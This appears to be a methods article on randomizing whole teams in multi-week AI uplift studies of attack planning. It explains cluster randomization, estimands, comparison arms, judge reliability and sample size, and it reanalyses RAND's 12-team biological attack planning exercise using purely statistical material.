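# Randomizing whole teams in multi-week attack-planning exercises: study designs for measuring what AI access adds

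## Why randomize whole teams

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much people's performance on a task changes when they have access to an AI system. Researchers give some participants the system, give the others a stated alternative such as an ordinary search engine, and compare the results. AI companies and governments use these studies to judge whether a model would help someone plan a serious attack. Researchers also use the method to study programming, teaching and legal work. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. Of the 16 studies the experts discussed, 15 used random assignment, seven were at least partly about misuse by an attacker, and the median sample was 110 people.

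In some misuse studies, a few people play an attacking group, work together for several weeks and write one plan, which expert judges then score. This kind of exercise is closer than a quiz to how a real group would work. It is also harder to run as an experiment, because team members share what they learn.

Researchers call each condition in an experiment an arm, and the condition without the AI system the comparison arm. An uplift figure means little unless readers know what the comparison arm had. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define uplift as the marginal gain over public tools alone, so their comparison participants had internet search. The same model would presumably have looked more useful if those participants had had no internet access. The word "uplift" is also slightly misleading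 because it presumes improvement, when the effect can be zero, or negative if the AI mostly wastes people's time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of this kind, prefers the neutral "treatment effect" for that reason.

### What random assignment buys

Researchers usually define the effect of AI access using the potential outcomes framework, in which every team has two potential scores. Y(1) is the score the team's plan would get with AI access, and Y(0) is the score it would get without it. The effect for that team is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each team writes its plan under only one condition.

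An example with four invented teams shows how an experiment gets around the problem. The table lists both potential scores for each team, though a real researcher could observe only one.

| Team | Score without AI, Y(0) | Score with AI, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The average effect is 1 point. Suppose the organizers give the AI to C and D, perhaps because those teams seemed keenest. C and D then score 6 and 8 with the AI, while A and B score 3 and 4 without it, so the averages differ by 3.5 points. C and D would have outscored A and B by 2 of those points even without the AI.

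Now suppose the organizers draw lots. There are six equally likely ways to pick two of the four teams, and they would produce differences of −1.5, 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3.5. These average exactly 1, the true effect. Random assignment permits a causal claim in the sense that the comparison is right on average over all possible draws. This holds even if nobody has measured how good the teams are or knows which of their qualities matter.

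Randomization doesn't guarantee that the one assignment actually drawn will give an accurate estimate. With four teams, an AI that raises scores by a point on average can appear to lower them by a point and a half. Adding teams brings the possible differences closer to the true value, but the difficulty of getting more teams causes much of the trouble with team studies.

### Group exercises and individual trials

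Studies of attack planning have mostly used two formats. One comes from red teaming, the security practice of having people play the adversary. Members of a red team divide the reading, argue over which option to pursue, and catch some of their own mistakes, but the exercise usually lacks a controlled comparison. Gupta and colleagues grant that red teaming is good at finding failures and at proving that a dangerous capability exists, but they do not think it gives a stable basis for judging whether model access helps a whole population of non-experts relative to a baseline. One alarming plan from a team with AI is not enough to judge this, because nobody knows what the same team would have written with a search engine.

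Studies that randomized teams have had very few of them. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research institute RAND, randomly assigned three-person teams in a seven-week exercise, but the core of the exercise was only 12 teams. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared that study with one in which OpenAI had participants work individually. Neither study found a statistically significant difference, and Walsh pointed out that the same gap in scores could have been significant with many more participants. AI companies had also published little. In the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers, only Anthropic had reported a trial of this sort, with groups of 8 to 10 participants who had up to two days to draft a plan.

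The other format randomizes individuals and has larger samples. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomized 153 novices, who then worked independently for eight weeks with messaging and email blocked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on the longest problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Such trials identify an effect cleanly by removing collaboration, so participants cannot split the work with a colleague or have anyone else read their drafts.

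AI may affect a team differently from a person working alone. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarizes an experiment with 776 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, who worked either alone or in teams, and either with or without AI. Individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it. This suggests that AI can do for a lone worker roughly what colleagues do, so a team, which already has colleagues, may gain less from it. But a team might instead gain more, because teammates can catch confident AI errors that would cause a novice working alone to fail. The task was product development, which is very different from a six-week planning exercise, so the size of the result can't safely be applied to one. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that an effect measured on individuals will be the same for teams.

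A trial of people working alone is still the right design if the concern is a lone attacker, but assessing the risk from small groups requires studying small groups.

### Why teammates cannot get separate assignments

One compromise is to keep the teams but randomize AI access among their members. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are a team, and only Ana is randomly assigned the AI. She asks it a question on Monday and brings the answer to Tuesday's meeting. Ben then rewrites his part of the plan, and Carla drops an idea that no longer fits. The judges give the finished plan a 5, but that score reflects the work of all three, so it can't show how Ana did compared with her teammates.

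Ana, Ben and Carla all have an outcome of 5 because they share one plan. The difference between the member with AI and the members without it is therefore zero, and would be whether the AI was useless or raised the plan's score from 2 to 5, so this comparison can't show what AI access did.

Even if each member's part is scored separately, comparing teammates with and without AI can underestimate its effect, because those without it benefit from talking to those who have it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every part would score 4 if nobody had AI, that access adds 1 point to a member's own part, and that each teammate with access adds another 0.25 points through conversation. If only one member of a three-person team has AI, that member's part scores 5 and the other two score 4.25, an apparent effect of 0.75. If all three have it, each part scores 5.5, which is 1.5 points above a team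 with none. The comparison within the team therefore measures only half the effect of giving everyone access, and it would measure even less if teammates helped each other more.

Statisticians call it interference when one person's assignment changes another person's outcome. The interference is a spillover when the benefit of AI access reaches people who were not supposed to have it. Experts consulted by Paskov and colleagues said the risk is greatest in close-knit settings such as classrooms, labs and workplaces, where people naturally exchange information. A planning team is about as close-knit as a study setting can get, and its members have to share information to do their work.

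*Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how AI help can spread within a team. In its experiment, 148 three-person teams designed products in 40-minute sessions, with a language model available to different teams at different stages. The model's answers appeared only on the screen of the member who asked, but they still reached the team's joint submission, some without ever coming up in the team's chat. The software also sent the team's 100 most recent chat messages to the model with every query, so one member's messages could shape the answer another member received. Access to the model also changed how teams worked. Teams that had it in the search stage wrote down an average of 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 in teams without AI. Because every member of a team had the same access, the experiment does not measure what an unassisted teammate gains, but it gives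 good reason to doubt that such a teammate could serve as an AI-free comparison.

Once teammates affect one another, a team has a potential score for every pattern of access, written Y(Ana, Ben, Carla), instead of just two. A team of three has eight such scores, from Y(0,0,0) to Y(1,1,1). Randomizing people one by one scatters teams across all eight patterns, so a simple comparison of people with and without AI blends them into a number with no clear interpretation.

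Cluster randomization solves this problem by randomly assigning whole groups to conditions, as education researchers do with whole schools. Either every member of a team gets the AI or no member does, so only Y(1,1,1) and Y(0,0,0) can occur. Each team is back to two potential scores, and the argument from drawing lots applies again with the team as the unit. Ana can talk freely to Ben because their conversations are now part of the effect under study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the general rule of matching the unit of randomization to the structure of the interference. Randomizing by team contains the interference only if nothing leaks from one team to another.

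Randomizing whole teams reduces the sample size and also makes it harder to tell why AI access changed a team's performance. The effect on a team includes what members learned from the AI, the work they stopped doing because the AI did it, and any arguments they no longer had. Comparing plan scores alone cannot separate these. For a decision about whether a model makes groups more capable, the combined effect is probably the right one to measure.

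### The designs, and a running example

Several designs combine the random assignment of a trial with the teamwork of a red-team exercise. In the simplest, a parallel-arm design, some teams have AI access throughout and the rest never do. A factorial design crosses AI access with another factor, such as training, so that the same teams provide evidence on both. In a crossover design, each team plans once with AI and once without, in random order. A partial-access design varies how many members of a team get the AI, so that researchers can measure spillover. A staggered-access design randomizes the week in which each team's access begins.

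We can compare the designs using an imaginary study of 24 three-person teams, or 72 participants. Each team works for six weeks and hands in one plan, which expert judges score from 1 to 9. Team scores within the same condition have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so roughly two in three teams would score within 0.9 points of their condition's average. In the parallel version, 12 teams have AI access and 12 do not.

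Randomizing 72 people as whole teams of three gives an experiment 24 statistical units. The same reduction occurs in published work. *tAIfa* (2025), a test of AI-generated feedback, recruited 54 people and had 18 teams to compare, 10 against 8. The median sample that Paskov and colleagues report, 110 people, would make 36 teams of three with two people left over.

Randomizing whole teams makes the estimate less precise. In the running example, the standard error of the difference between two arms of 12 teams is 0.9 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 0.37 points, so a 95% confidence interval would reach roughly three-quarters of a point either side of the estimate. If the estimate were that AI access raised plan scores by half a point, the interval would still include the possibility that it lowered them. If the same 72 people had worked alone and their plans had varied as much, the standard error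 would have been about 0.21 points.

An analyst who enters each team's score three times, once per member, would get the same 0.21 from the team study, but it would be wrong. Three copies of one plan contain no more information than one copy, so the true variance is three times what this calculation assumes. Statisticians call this factor the design effect.

Adding teams to recover the lost precision also takes a lot of work. Huang and colleagues planned for 30 teams per arm and calculated that this would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, or two-thirds of a point on the running example's scale. Thirty teams per arm was feasible because a session lasted 40 minutes. In a six-week exercise, each additional team requires 18 person-weeks. Adding a fourth member to each existing team would require 144 person-weeks and still leave 24 plans to compare.

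## The first randomized team exercise: RAND's study of 12 teams

The RAND study closely resembles the running example. Teams of three each spent several weeks writing one plan, and judges scored the plans from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues ran the exercise in 2023 to test whether a language model helped people plan a biological attack more than the internet alone did. RAND published the results in January 2024 as report RR-A2977-2. The language models dated from summer 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The design is still instructive because the researchers did much of what a team trial should do, but their estimate was too imprecise to settle the question.

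### Scenarios, teams and access

The researchers wrote four scenarios, which they call vignettes, each with its own attacking group, aims and resources. Three teams worked on each scenario, all with internet access. One of the three also had a model the researchers call LLM A, and another had a second model, LLM B. In total, four teams had only the internet and eight also had AI. RAND did not name the models. Gupta and colleagues write at one point that the study tested GPT-4, but their table of earlier studies lists the models as anonymized.

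RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Each team had seven calendar weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work. The 12 teams could therefore spend up to 2,880 hours in total to produce 12 plan scores.

Published summaries give different sizes for the study. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, lists a sample of 45, the number of participants (27 from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific). Gupta and colleagues list 15 teams. Both figures include three extra teams with a different mix of skills. The main comparison excludes those teams, so its result is based on 12 scores.

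Mouton and colleagues randomly assigned the 12 main teams to scenarios and to kinds of access. Each scenario had one team with each kind of access, so a hard scenario could not lower the scores of only one arm. The scenarios served as blocks, which are sets of similar units that each contain every condition. This was a good precaution, because the average score was 2.69 in the first scenario and 4.22 in the second. If the internet-only teams had all been given the second scenario, they would probably have looked much better than they were.

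The long working period was another strength. A team that got a poor answer from a model had time to notice, look elsewhere and change its plan, as a real group would. In a session of a few hours, the team might have used the same answer in its final draft.

It is less clear whether the researchers kept the internet-only teams from using AI. They barred every team from using the dark web, printed material and sources in languages other than English, and gave the AI teams their models through a custom chat interface. But their list of restrictions does not mention public chatbots, which anyone with an internet connection could already use in 2023. If an internet-only team did use one, both arms had some AI access, and the measured difference between them was probably smaller than the true effect of having AI.

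### How the judges scored the plans

Eight judges scored the plans. Four were experts in biology and rated each plan's biological feasibility, and four were experts in security and rated its operational feasibility. Both ratings used the same 9-point scale, on which 1 meant an unworkable plan and 9 a flawless one. The researchers then combined the two into what they call a viability score, using the geometric mean:

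viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

The geometric mean penalizes a plan that is strong in operations but weak in biology, or the reverse. A plan rated 3 on both gets a 3, while a plan rated 5 on one and 1 on the other gets about 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3. Mouton and colleagues chose the geometric mean because an attack needs both parts to work. One team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability score of 2.37 instead of an ordinary average of 2.88. The choice hardly affected the study's overall result, because the AI teams were behind by 0.22 points with either method.

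The judges rated the plans using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings, hear one another's reasons and then rate again. They sent in initial scores before meeting for two days. For each plan, the judge with the lowest score explained their reasons first, then the judge with the highest, and the others added anything those two had missed. Everyone then submitted a final score. This process makes each score less dependent on one judge's misreading.

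Mouton and colleagues do not say whether the judges knew which teams had used a model. This is a serious gap because that knowledge could have biased their judgments in either direction. A judge who expects AI to help may read an AI-assisted plan more generously, while one who distrusts chatbots may look harder for errors in it. Half of the judges came from RAND or Gryphon Scientific, which had supplied all the players, so some judges could have known who was in which arm.

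Blind judging is especially valuable in this kind of study because the players usually can't be blind. They know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and their expectations may change how they work. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered blind judging a partial remedy. Gupta and colleagues used it in their own later study. Before the judges saw the plans, staff also removed remarks that would have revealed the model.

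### The 12 scores and the published tests

These are the viability scores of the 12 main teams.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30 points, 0.22 below the average for the internet-only teams. No plan reached 7, where the scale's "satisfactory" range begins. The pooled within-group standard deviation was 0.89 points, nearly the same as the 0.9 used in the running example.

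Mouton and colleagues tested the difference for both models together and for each separately, and did the same for the two component ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams with AI scored than the internet-only teams, with p-values in brackets.

| Teams with AI | Viability | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model | −0.22 (0.64) | −0.75 (0.37) | +0.31 (0.41) |
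| LLM A | +0.12 (0.87) | −0.50 (0.68) | +0.88 (0.14) |
| LLM B | −0.56 (0.25) | −1.00 (0.22) | −0.25 (0.56) |

A p-value of 0.64 means that if the models made no difference, a gap of at least 0.22 points in either direction would occur about 64% of the time. None of the nine comparisons came close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The lowest p-value, for LLM A on operational feasibility, is one we might expect to see among nine tests even if neither model had any effect.

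These results are only weak evidence that the models were useless. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the overall effect of roughly −1.25 to +0.80 points, so the data are consistent with an AI that improved plans by three-quarters of a point or made them a full point worse. The published tests also treat the teams as two unrelated groups and don't block by scenario.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. They write that it could have detected a change of about 1.0 points, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Both statements look optimistic. An observed gap had to be about 1.0 to be significant, so the study would have missed a true effect of that size about half the time. RAND's t-value, which is the difference divided by its standard error, was −0.49. With ten times as many teams and the same difference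 and spread, it would be about −1.5, still short of the 2 or so (in either direction) that significance requires.

The researchers also read the chat logs and interviewed the teams, which suggested possible reasons for the scores. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and some thought it had slowed them down. These accounts are consistent with a small or negative effect, though Mouton and colleagues say they don't have enough evidence to explain LLM B's lower scores.

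The interviews also give a reason to be careful with participants' opinions of a model. The LLM B team in the first scenario reported getting the information it needed, but then received the lowest score of the 12 teams.

### The three extra teams

RAND also ran three teams with different skills, all using a model on the third scenario. Two of them, which the researchers call crimson cells, had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The third, the black cell, was very experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. The researchers added it partway through, after seeing the main teams struggle to get useful help.

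These teams landed at both ends of the range. The crimson cells scored 2.12 with LLM A and 1.25 with LLM B, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 plans. The black cell scored 5.24 with LLM B, the highest. (The 1.25 may be a misprint. The two component ratings given for that team are 3.00 and 1.25, which would combine to 1.94. The team would come last either way.)

Mouton and colleagues inferred that team composition appears to be a greater source of variation than model access. Walsh likewise wrote that who is on the team probably matters more. These three teams are poor evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be true, since people who know a subject generally write better plans about it.

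With only two extra teams of one type and one of the other, a type's result can't be separated from the luck of having a particularly good or bad team. The 12 main teams had roughly similar suggested line-ups, but their scores still ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. A single score of 5.24 is only slightly above that range. All three extra teams also faced the same scenario, which may have suited some skills better than others.

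The black cell's score is hard to compare with the rest for another reason. The team started and finished late, so only two biology experts and two operations experts rated its plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would leave the black cell at about 4.7, still well ahead of the other teams on that scenario but no longer the highest of the 15.

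Comparing the two sources of variation is also a problem in itself. The 0.22-point effect of access is a difference between averages, in which the peculiarities of individual teams partly cancel out. The four-point gap between the black cell and the weaker crimson cell is a difference between two individual teams, chosen because they were the best and the worst. A gap of that kind will nearly always be larger, even when team composition has no effect.

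None of the extra teams worked without a model, so the results can't show how much the models helped them, as Mouton and colleagues concede. With only the internet, the crimson cells might have done even worse, or they might have done better because they would not have spent time on a tool they didn't know how to use. Finding out would take several teams of each type, with access randomized within each type. Mouton and colleagues describe all 15 teams as randomly assigned to their access conditions, but one team was recruited specifically to see what skilled users could do with a model, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. The causal comparison is much safer without the extra teams.

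### How far the result reaches

Mouton and colleagues estimated the effect of giving two models, with safeguards on, to teams made up mostly of professional researchers. They did not test models without safeguards or models specially trained for the task. They also point out that their players may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, and that writing a plan is much easier than carrying one out.

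Some of the variation between teams came from how the exercise was run. Teams disagreed about how ambitious their scenario required them to be, and members had different deadlines and could commit different amounts of effort. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. That arm had only four teams, so one team's reaction to its instructions could affect a quarter of the arm's results. For future studies, the researchers proposed using more teams with more standardized skills, giving everyone the same basic information at the start, and dividing the two broad ratings into finer ones.

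RAND's public conclusions went further than the data. According to the report's key findings, attack planning was beyond what the models could assist with, and Walsh quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by anyone other than a state. Walsh objected that the study had examined only planning. Even for planning, the confidence interval does not rule out an improvement of most of a point. Elsewhere in the report, Mouton and colleagues write more cautiously that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

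The conclusion is also dated. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could by then guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They did not repeat the team experiment, so their paper doesn't show that the 2024 estimate was wrong for 2023 models.

Most later experiments have used much shorter exercises. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes teams of two who planned for six hours with either the internet alone or the internet and a model. Meta ran a preliminary study to work out how large a sample it needed, and found no significant uplift. Gupta and colleagues collected plans from 527 participants in six-hour sessions, with four more hours for those who revised their plans, and found material uplift in one of four weapon domains.

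## Deciding which effect to estimate and what to score

RAND's teams of three planned for seven weeks, while Meta's teams of two planned for six hours, so the two studies could both have correctly found different effects even with the same model. Researchers therefore need to decide which effect they want to measure, which statisticians call the estimand, before they recruit anyone. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, recommends defining the estimand before choosing the method of analysis.

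### Writing the estimand

*Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides an estimand into five parts. The table gives each part for one version of the running example.

| Part | Running example |
|---|---|
| Population | Three-person teams of science graduates with no specialist training in the subject |
| Conditions | One fixed version of a model, with safeguards off, plus the web; against the web with AI tools blocked |
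| Outcome | Score from 1 to 9 for the plan each team hands in after six weeks |
| Summary | Difference between the two arms' average scores |
| Intercurrent events | Teams count in their assigned arm however little they use the AI; a team that breaks up without a plan scores 1 |

Intercurrent events happen after the start and affect what an outcome means or whether there is one. For example, some teams may hardly open the chatbot. Counting them in the AI arm measures the effect of offering access, which is close to what a company does when it releases a model. Dropping them would remove the least interested teams from the AI arm but not from the comparison arm. Leaving out teams that fall apart causes a similar problem, because it makes whichever arm lost more weak teams look better. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who quit or missed too many sessions as not having finished.

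The AI system may change during a study that lasts for weeks. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as three companies released them, including GPT-5 about six weeks into the eight-week trial. They therefore estimated the effect of access to whatever those companies offered that summer. Paskov and colleagues note that such a comparison can still be fair if the change reaches everyone with access at once, but it no longer describes one fixed system. A study meant to inform a decision about one model should use the same version throughout.

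One of their interviewees also complained that people confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice. Training the teams brings a study closer to measuring the second. But if only the AI arm is trained, the training itself may teach those teams something about the subject. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone the same four-hour course before randomization.

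*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence template for checking the wording of the final claim, which should name the population, the AI access, the size of the change, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. RAND's public conclusion about attack risk does not fit this template.

### Choosing the comparison

The same model can have several correct uplift figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teams would average these scores under four conditions.

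| Condition | Average plan score |
|---|---|
| Web without AI | 4.0 |
| Web and AI that is already public | 4.7 |
| Web and the new model, safeguards on | 4.8 |
| Web and the new model, safeguards off | 5.4 |

Teams using the new model without safeguards score 1.4 points higher than teams with no AI, 0.7 points higher than teams with public AI, and 0.6 points higher than teams with the safeguarded version.

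The 1.4-point figure is the total contribution of AI, and it suits a policy with a fixed reference point. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk by whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021.

A company deciding whether to release one more model may care more about the 0.7, since attackers can already use the public systems. But this reference point moves with each release. If five successive models each add 0.3 points to the one before, teams end up 1.5 points better off, although no single comparison looked alarming. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts called this a "boiling frog" problem.

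The 0.6 measures how much help the safeguards block. It is weak evidence of whether the model is dangerous, because a difference of zero could mean either that the safeguards don't work or that the model had no useful help for them to block.

Splitting 24 teams across all four conditions would leave six in each and raise the standard error of any one comparison from 0.37 to 0.52 points. A study of this size usually has enough teams for only one comparison, which should be the one the decision depends on.

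### What "internet only" means in 2026

In early studies, internet access was a reasonable stand-in for having no AI. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of 100 people, used existing internet resources as its baseline. But search engines now return AI answers, and AI writes many of the pages they find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that comparison participants may get AI help this way, even if they never open a chatbot.

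If the comparison teams use the ordinary web, including its AI answers, the study is comparing against public AI, whatever the comparison is called. To get closer to a no-AI comparison, researchers have to restrict web access. Hong and colleagues used device and network firewalls to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, and let participants read forums but not post. These restrictions would still let through pages written by AI.

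A third option is to imitate the web of an earlier year. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, Anthropic has described its comparison as "2023 level online resources". The public already had ChatGPT by then, so the date alone doesn't show whether the comparison excluded AI. Researchers could restrict teams to pages archived before a cut-off date, but the teams would lose several years of ordinary publications as well as AI, and the measured effect would include both losses.

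### Team outcomes and individual outcomes

A plan score measures the team, but a study can also measure each member, for example with a knowledge test taken alone or a subtask completed without help. AI access can raise one kind of score and lower the other. A team might write a better plan because the AI did the reading, while its members learn less than they would have without it. Individual tests are worth including if the concern is what people could do later, after losing access.

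For individual outcomes, researchers must also specify whether the estimand averages over people or over teams. Kahan and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial in which the treatment adds 5 points in three groups of 10 people and 1 point in three groups of 100. The average effect is 1.4 points when taken over people but 3 points when taken over groups. The two averages are equal when every team has three people, but they can differ if some teams lose members and the effect in those teams differs from the effect in the others.

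In the running example, individual tests would give 72 results, but teammates resemble each other, so these carry less information than results from 72 unrelated people. The plans give only 24 results, however many members, judges or scored steps contribute to them. Counting members, judges or steps as if they were extra teams is the unit-of-analysis error.

Entering a team's score more than once makes the estimated effect look more precise than it is. In a study of six teams, for example, the three with AI score 4, 5 and 6, and the three without it score 3, 4 and 5. The difference is 1 point with a standard error of 0.82, and a t-test gives a p-value of 0.29. Entering each score once per member leaves the difference at 1 point but cuts the standard error to 0.41 and the p-value to 0.03. If judges gave ten sections of each plan the same score as the whole, entering every section separately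 would push the p-value below 0.0001. Real section scores would vary more, so the distortion would be smaller, but the study would still have only six plans.

The simplest remedy is to reduce each team's data to one number before comparing the arms. RAND's eight judges produced 96 final ratings of the 12 main plans, and the researchers rightly tested 12 scores, one per plan.

### What extra judges buy

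Extra judges make each plan's score less noisy. Let r be the reliability of a single judge, meaning the share of the variance in that judge's scores that comes from real differences between plans. If V is the variance between plans and E is the variance of one judge's errors, then r = V / (V + E). Averaging k judges divides the error variance by k, provided their errors are independent. The reliability of the average is therefore:

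V / (V + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose the running example's standard deviation of 0.9 comes from plans scored by four judges, each with a reliability of 0.5. The table shows how changing the number of judges would affect the study with the same 24 teams.

| Judges per plan | Reliability of the average | Standard error of the difference between arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
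| 4 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The first few judges help the most. With only one judge, the study would need about 38 teams to match 24 teams with four judges. Returns shrink after that because more judging can't remove the real differences between teams. Even perfect scoring would help only as much as adding six teams.

The formula overstates the gain if judges influence each other, so researchers should estimate r from the scores judges give before any discussion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a minimum reliability of about 0.70. The average score from three such judges would have a reliability of 0.75.

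Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. The same guidelines warn that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency. If every judge adds half a point for polished prose, the average of eight judges' scores is inflated by the same half point as a single judge's score. Hiding which arm a team was in doesn't help much either, because the judges can still see the polish. Requiring all teams to fill in the same terse template might reduce the bias.

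### The average score or the share of strong teams

The average across teams may be the wrong summary if the danger comes from the best few. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that the choice of outcome should follow from an explicit account of the attacker. The relevant outcome is success or failure by a deadline for some attackers and how much they achieve for others.

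Suppose comparison teams average 4 points and only a plan scoring at least 6 would worry anyone. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.9, about 1.3% of comparison teams reach 6. If AI adds one point to every team's score, 13% do, ten times as many. AI could also increase this share without changing the average, and a comparison of averages would miss that effect. For example, if AI helped strong teams and misled weak ones, so that the average stayed at 4 but the standard deviation grew to 1.4, about 8% of teams would reach 6.

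Reducing scores to above or below a threshold (dichotomizing) discards information, because it treats a 5.9 like a 2 and a 6.1 like a 9. In the case where AI adds a point to every team's score, the most likely result is one or two plans above the threshold among the 12 teams with AI and none among the teams without it. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, requires at least five against none to reach significance. A study would get that result less than 2% of the time, whereas comparing average scores would detect the same effect about 70% of the time.

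The loss depends on where the threshold lies. If AI shifts every score by a small amount, d standard deviations, the share above a threshold c standard deviations from the average rises by about d × φ(c), where φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the share above the threshold. Compared with using the full scores, the threshold therefore keeps this fraction of the information:

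φ(c)² / (p(1 − p))

| Threshold | Share of teams above it | 24 teams are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| At the average | 50% | 15 teams |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 11 teams |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2% | 3 teams |

Hong and colleagues had this problem with a much larger sample. Their primary outcome was whether a participant completed a sequence of three laboratory tasks. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only five people (6.6%) succeeded without AI and four (5.2%) with it. They calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

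With 24 teams, the average score is probably the better main outcome, even if the worry is about the best teams. Researchers can still report the share of teams above a threshold, along with all 24 scores and the spread in each arm. They should fix the threshold beforehand, because moving it by half a point can change the result. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the study ended, though before they learned who was in which arm.

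### Milestones and the primary outcome

To see where teams got stuck, judges in the six-week exercise could score drafts from weeks two and four in addition to giving a final score. Romero-Severson and colleagues used similar stages in a ten-person pilot of a three-day laboratory task. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. Nearly everyone passed the first day, and the remaining failures all came on the second.

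Comparing only the people who reached the second day would give three of five versus one of four, but those are no longer the randomized groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend letting people attempt each stage even if they failed the previous one. The alternative is to keep everyone in the denominator.

Milestones also need to come early enough to separate participants who have made real progress from those who have barely begun. Hong and colleagues found that theirs came too late to do this. When they broke the tasks into smaller steps, the AI arm was ahead on 21 of 22. This favors AI more than the primary result does, but the 22 comparisons aren't independent, since the same people appear at every step and anyone who reached a late step had passed the earlier ones.

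Each extra outcome adds another chance of finding a difference that isn't there. With three independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%, and with 12 it is 46%. Draft scores from the same team would be correlated, which lowers these figures but not to 5%. Researchers usually guard against this by publicly registering one primary outcome before the study starts, such as the average plan score at week six, and labeling all others secondary.

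Romero-Severson and colleagues would go further and replace formal tests in uplift studies with detailed description at each stage, because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. That is reasonable with ten participants, since almost no result would have been significant. But description alone cannot show whether the model helped or the teams given it happened to be stronger, and researchers who name a primary outcome can still collect the rest of the data.

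## Working out how many teams are needed

The number of teams needed to measure an effect depends on the outcome researchers choose. If each member has a separate outcome, such as a test taken alone, the number depends partly on how alike teammates are. For a plan score, it depends on how much teams differ from one another.

### How alike teammates are

Suppose every participant takes a test alone at the end of the six weeks, and the scores in each arm have a variance of 100. Some of that variance, say 30, comes from differences between teams, perhaps because some organized their reading better. The other 70 comes from differences between members of the same team. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that lies between teams:

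ICC = between-team variance / (between-team variance + within-team variance) = 30 / (30 + 70) = 0.3

An ICC of 0 means that teammates' scores are no more alike than the scores of people on different teams, and an ICC of 1 means that everyone on a team gets the same score.

Averaging the scores of a three-person team partly cancels out the differences between its members, but not the difference between that team and other teams, which all three members share. The variance of the team's average is therefore 30 + 70/3, or 53.3, compared with 100/3, or 33.3, for the average of three unrelated people. The design effect is the ratio of these two variances, or 1.6.

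The general formula follows in the same way. If T is the total variance and m is the team size, the between-team variance is ICC × T and the within-team variance is (1 − ICC) × T. The variance of a team's average is then:

ICC × T + (1 − ICC) × T/m = (T/m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

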